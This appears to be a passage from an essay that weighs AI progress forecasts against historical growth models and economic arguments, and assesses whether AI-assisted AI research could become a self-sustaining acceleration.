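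The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace throughout, that date moves to March 2028, and at 75% it moves to November 2027. The calculation is rough, because the scenario's progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, so an early delay could compound. The writers also graded their own forecast, as Kurzweil did, although they found progress slower than they had predicted. The error is small next to those in the 1969 forecasts, but a year or so of data is too little to compare this forecast with one that ran for fifteen years.

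AI has so far progressed faster than the superforecasters expected and more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Quoting only one of these forecasts would make AI seem either to have exceeded all expectations or to have fallen short of them.

Forecasts of general AI can't be scored yet, but we can track how they have changed. In 2020, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected the first general AI system around 2050. By early 2025 they expected it around 2030, and by 2026 the expected date had moved later again. A group with no consistent bias should revise its date earlier about as often as later. A shift of some twenty years in one direction suggests that the 2020 date was too late, judged by later forecasts, which could themselves be wrong. The expected date also depends on the site's definition, which requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car from the instructions.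 Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the date even if language models improved as fast as anyone expected.

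## Growth models and the argument from past change to AI

Past forecasts and trends cannot by themselves show how AI will affect the pace of technology. Three common arguments connect the past to AI. One appeals to precedent, another to a long-run trend in economic growth, and the third to a mechanism, namely AI systems doing research. Writers often fail to distinguish these arguments, although the evidence for each is different.

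### The argument from precedent

1. Technology has sometimes changed enormously within a lifetime, as flight did between 1903 and 1969.
2. Well-informed people thought some of these changes impossible, or very remote, shortly before they happened.
3. So nobody should dismiss a forecast of very fast change just because it sounds outlandish.

Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, but it shows only that such a forecast has some chance of being right. The argument doesn't show whether that chance is 1% or 60%.

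Flight is also an imperfect precedent for many AI forecasts, because it changed quickly while the rest of the economy grew at ordinary rates, and those forecasts concern the whole economy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in less than three years, and no large country has ever grown that fast for long.

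The past rise in the growth rate is a closer precedent. World output grew by perhaps 0.1% a year before 1500 and has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. That is roughly a thirtyfold increase, while going from 3% to 30% would be a tenfold one. But the earlier rise took centuries, and one rise doesn't show that another is coming.

### The argument from trend

1. For thousands of years, economic growth has become faster as the world economy has become larger.
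2. Whatever caused this is still at work.
3. So growth will go on accelerating, and will reach extraordinary rates within decades.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes the classic case for the claim about the past and offers a reason for it. Inventing something takes the same effort however many people use it. A population twice as large should have twice as many inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population. Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that better technology used to lead to more people rather than richer ones. The population growth rate is then also proportional to population, so population grows hyperbolically.

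The table tests this on some of Kremer's figures. Each growth rate covers the period from the year shown to the next date in the full series. If the simple model were exactly right, the last column would be constant.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth (% a year) | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
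| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 0.4 |

From 1500 to 1960, the ratio of the annual growth rate to population stays between about 0.5% and 0.7% per billion people while population grows sevenfold, a good fit for such a simple model. The ratio varies widely before 1500 and falls after 1960. At 0.6% per billion, today's population of a little over eight billion would be growing by about 5% a year, but it is growing by less than 1%.

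Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. After that, technology and population grew faster in the regions that had started with more people. The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on estimates of total world population, but it covers only a handful of cases.

### Roodman's curve and Hanson's steps

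Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960. It reached infinity in 2026, and they jokingly set the date at Friday 13 November. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a more careful curve to world output, which rises from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $74 trillion in 2019 at constant prices. Without its random shocks, the equation is roughly:

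growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model for population. If B is above 0, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, so every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and shortens the next doubling by about a third.

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. On this pattern the next doubling would take 13 years, the one after that nine, and then six. Infinitely many more doublings would fit into about 41 years, ending around 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output. In one of his simulations, explosive growth uses up natural resources and output collapses.

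Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes much the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Output doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. These three exponentials miss the data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, though they have more adjustable parameters.

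Each jump divided the doubling time by between 140 and 250, so another jump of that size would reduce it to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. This range, which Hanson himself calls "remarkably precise", shouldn't inspire much confidence, because it relies on two economic transitions and an earlier one from the growth of animal brains. A version with four periods fits the data nearly as well, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The predicted timing is no more reliable, since by Hanson's preferred version the next period should have started in 1976 or 1996.

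### Objections about the ancient data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better archaeological data are, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend that began with farming.

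Historians had to guess the size of ancient populations that had no census, and their guesses partly reflected their own ideas of how populations grow. A growth model that fits these guesses may only be reproducing the historians' assumptions.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano concedes, in a reply to Garfinkel, that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show anything. He gives more weight to the period after 1500, when the data are better and growth accelerated more or less continuously. A few separate exponentials describe that pattern badly. Roodman, replying in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B is 1, although any B above 0 implies an explosion. But he finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, because world output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 each exceeded at least 90% of his model's simulations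 from earlier data.

Holden Karnofsky, who has used accelerating growth in his own case for transformative AI, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems fair. The growth rate clearly rose between 1500 and 1960, but the surviving evidence probably can't show whether this continued a ten-thousand-year-old trend.

### The slowdown since about 1960

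The evidence that the old cause is still at work is much weaker. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s. In Roodman's series, output since 1990 has repeatedly been lower than his model predicts from earlier history. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds growth in the last half-century far behind the long-run trend.

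Growth in output per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant for 150 years. Davidson's explanation is the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries get richer. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Once richer parents started having fewer children, extra output stopped producing extra inventors.

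So the feedback that may have caused the trend has largely stopped, and extending the curve to 2047 doesn't account for this. AI could restart it, because a company with more money can buy more computers and run more AIs on them to do research. The forecast then depends on what those AIs can do, and the ancient data hardly matter. History adds at most some evidence that this kind of feedback has worked before, slowly and with people instead of AIs.

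### The argument from mechanism

1. AI systems can do a growing share of research.
2. Companies can multiply AI researchers much faster than the number of human researchers grows.
3. More research effort makes technology improve faster.
4. So technology will improve much faster than it does now.

Economists examine the link from effort to progress with an idea-production equation. Kremer discusses a version by the economist Charles Jones, which in its general form is:

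new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the existing stock of ideas, or the level of technology, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the effect of additional effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they have only 1.4 times as many, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) gives the effect of what people already know, which can help research or can mean that the easy discoveries have gone. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

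growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

When β (beta) is above zero, each 1 per cent improvement takes more effort than the last, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. Growth can stay steady only if research effort keeps rising. If effort rises by n per cent a year, technology eventually grows by n × λ/β per cent a year.

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and research effort rises by 2% a year, so technology also grows by 2% a year. Now suppose AI doubles that effort overnight, after which effort again rises by 2% a year.

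| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology (% a year) | Level of technology compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.18 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.86 |

The growth rate doubles at once and then drifts back towards 2%, while the level of technology approaches twice what it would have been. A bigger one-off increase in effort would raise the growth rate more, but that rise would also fade.

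A lasting acceleration needs feedback from technology to research. Suppose better technology increases output and the extra output pays for more AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to technology. Substituting A for R then makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). In the next table, λ stays at 1, growth starts at 2% a year and only β varies.

| Year | Growth if β = 1.5 (% a year) | Growth if β = 1 (% a year) | Growth if β = 0.5 (% a year) |
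|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 75 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | no finite value |

Growth fades despite the feedback if the ratio λ/β is below 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and explodes if it is above 1. Even in the explosive case, the growth rate takes 50 years to double, so the three economies would be hard to tell apart in noisy data for a long time.

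If λ is 1, the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured gives rough values for β. For computer chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, so β is about 0.2 and λ/β is about 5. For the whole American economy, β is about 3 and λ/β is about a third. On these figures, progress in chips could accelerate itself if better chips led to a proportional increase in chip researchers, but productivity growth across the economy could not, even with a proportional increase in researchers.

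That still leaves out output spent on everything else. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. In the first generation it invests enough to add one unit of each. Doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can then add four units of each, which makes six, and output rises to 36. A generation later it reaches 1,764. Output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49, although the return on each unit of research spending has not improved.

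In the real economy this doesn't happen, because more output no longer leads to more workers. If machines could do all the work that people do, more output would lead to more machine workers, and growth could accelerate even with a β of 3. This is the core of Davidson's case for taking explosive growth seriously. The case depends on nearly complete automation, which is a much stronger assumption than AI helping with research.

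### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the less extreme claim that a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce more than a century of progress in ten years. The idea-production equation gives a quick check on whether a thousandfold increase is enough.

A century of productivity growth at 1% a year multiplies productivity by 2.7. To fit this into ten years, growth has to be ten times as fast. With a β of 3, each further improvement would also be about 20 times as hard (2.7 cubed) by the end of the decade, so research effort would have to reach 200 times today's level (10 × 20). If researchers get in each other's way, so that λ is only 0.5, and λ/β stays at a third, effort would have to reach about 2,000 times today's level. A thousandfold increase lies between the two, so the fact that ideas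 are getting harder to find doesn't refute the claim.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar figure for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He didn't expect more because cells and animals grow at their own speed, much of the necessary data doesn't exist, and clinical trials and regulators take time. His tenfold estimate already allows for these delays, which makes it more credible than one made by putting a thousandfold increase in effort straight into an equation, but it still depends on one person's judgement of how long the delays are.

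### Bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the main economic objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If production needs several things that can't easily replace each other, the one that improves most slowly limits total output. Farming became so much more productive that it shrank to a small part of the economy, while services that had hardly improved came to dominate. The paper also describes conditions under which automation would cause explosive growth, so it supports the sceptics only if the bottlenecks are real.

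Suppose training an AI model takes two processes, each using one unit of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 1.01, a further gain of just 9%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI can't improve the other process.

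The same reasoning applies to research in general. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast. Doing a century of research in a decade therefore requires AI to speed up nearly all of the work, including the experiments.

For AI research, the most likely bottleneck is computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers with no additional computers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Some algorithms also improve results only at large scale. In an extreme model in the paper's appendix, capability equals computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of computing power adds nothing.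 With 10 units of computing power, algorithms of quality 5 give a capability of 50, and algorithms of quality 10 or 1,000 give 100.

People who expect an explosion reasonably reply that researchers adapt to what is scarce. With plenty of AI labour and few computers, they would run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and look for algorithms that work well at small scale. They have had little reason to do so while computing power kept growing. Nobody knows how far this would go. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

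Some bottlenecks are political, such as planning refusals, which better algorithms can do little to overcome. Local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to figures in the same paper.

### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change. Factories took decades to adopt electricity, and they expect AI adoption to take decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

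The survey figures, which show that many people use AI at work but few use it daily, support their objection for the economy as a whole. The objection is weaker against the idea that AI will speed up AI research, because that research happens in a few companies whose staff build the tools, can adopt them the same day and have every reason to. Research at these companies could speed up even if hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt AI.

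Slow diffusion could still affect AI companies by limiting their funding. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI, but investors fund much of their spending. If customers take decades to find good uses for AI, investors may lose patience well before then, and the companies would buy computers more slowly. The feedback loop in which better AI leads to more output, and more output to more computers, therefore depends on the same customers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as slow to adopt AI.

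Acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI research could then speed up without AI getting better any faster at most other jobs.

### How strong the feedback is now

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not, even if research were fully automated. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and those models help find still better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1.

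- The return to research, which is λ/β again. They put it at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort that went into improving them both roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in capability from better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- The additional research effort that comes from each ECI point.

With a return of 1, a doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep the loop going. Spread over 4.5 points, that is about 15% more effort per point.

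They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. In February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. By spring 2026, staff surveyed at Anthropic thought AI made them four times as productive, and the company's best public models had gained about 16 points over the same period. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, so by this estimate the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

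The 9% is probably too high. It relies on people's own estimates, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. People's time is also only one input to research. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as one study of model training found, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and most of the benefit may have come recently. If all of it came in the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

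The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has the efficiency of AI algorithms growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the ECI. A tenfold gain should add 15 points a year, and the usual four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute should add about ten more, for a total of about 25. The index has actually risen by about 15 points a year. A threefold gain would bring the expected total to 17, so the threshold of 15% looks better supported.

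### Spending and results

AI companies are using more AI in their research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. These figures measure inputs to research, so they would look the same even if much of the spending were wasted.

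AI looks less impressive when its results are tested. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people had made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six AI models the improved program and up to $10,000 each to speed it up further, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and its work so far to picking the low-hanging fruit. People had already made most of the easy improvements in the speedrun, so the test was hard. It is a fair test of whether AI can replace researchers, but less so of whether AI saves them time.

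Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, mostly because of AI. That is just short of a doubling, so the two findings differ little.

Even a true doubling would not mean an explosion had begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the number of people each patient infects. For AI, it is roughly how much further improvement each improvement causes in the next round of development. If the number is 0.5, one improvement leads to half an improvement in the next round, a quarter in the one after, and so on, for a total of two. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, but it isn't accelerating. If the number is 1.2, successive improvements grow without limit, although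 an outsider might not notice the difference in the first few rounds.

A company's speed is therefore weak evidence of whether its progress will be self-reinforcing. A better sign would be whether each new model adds more to research than the previous one did. To estimate this, outsiders would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on AI labour, and asked the companies to publish all these figures.
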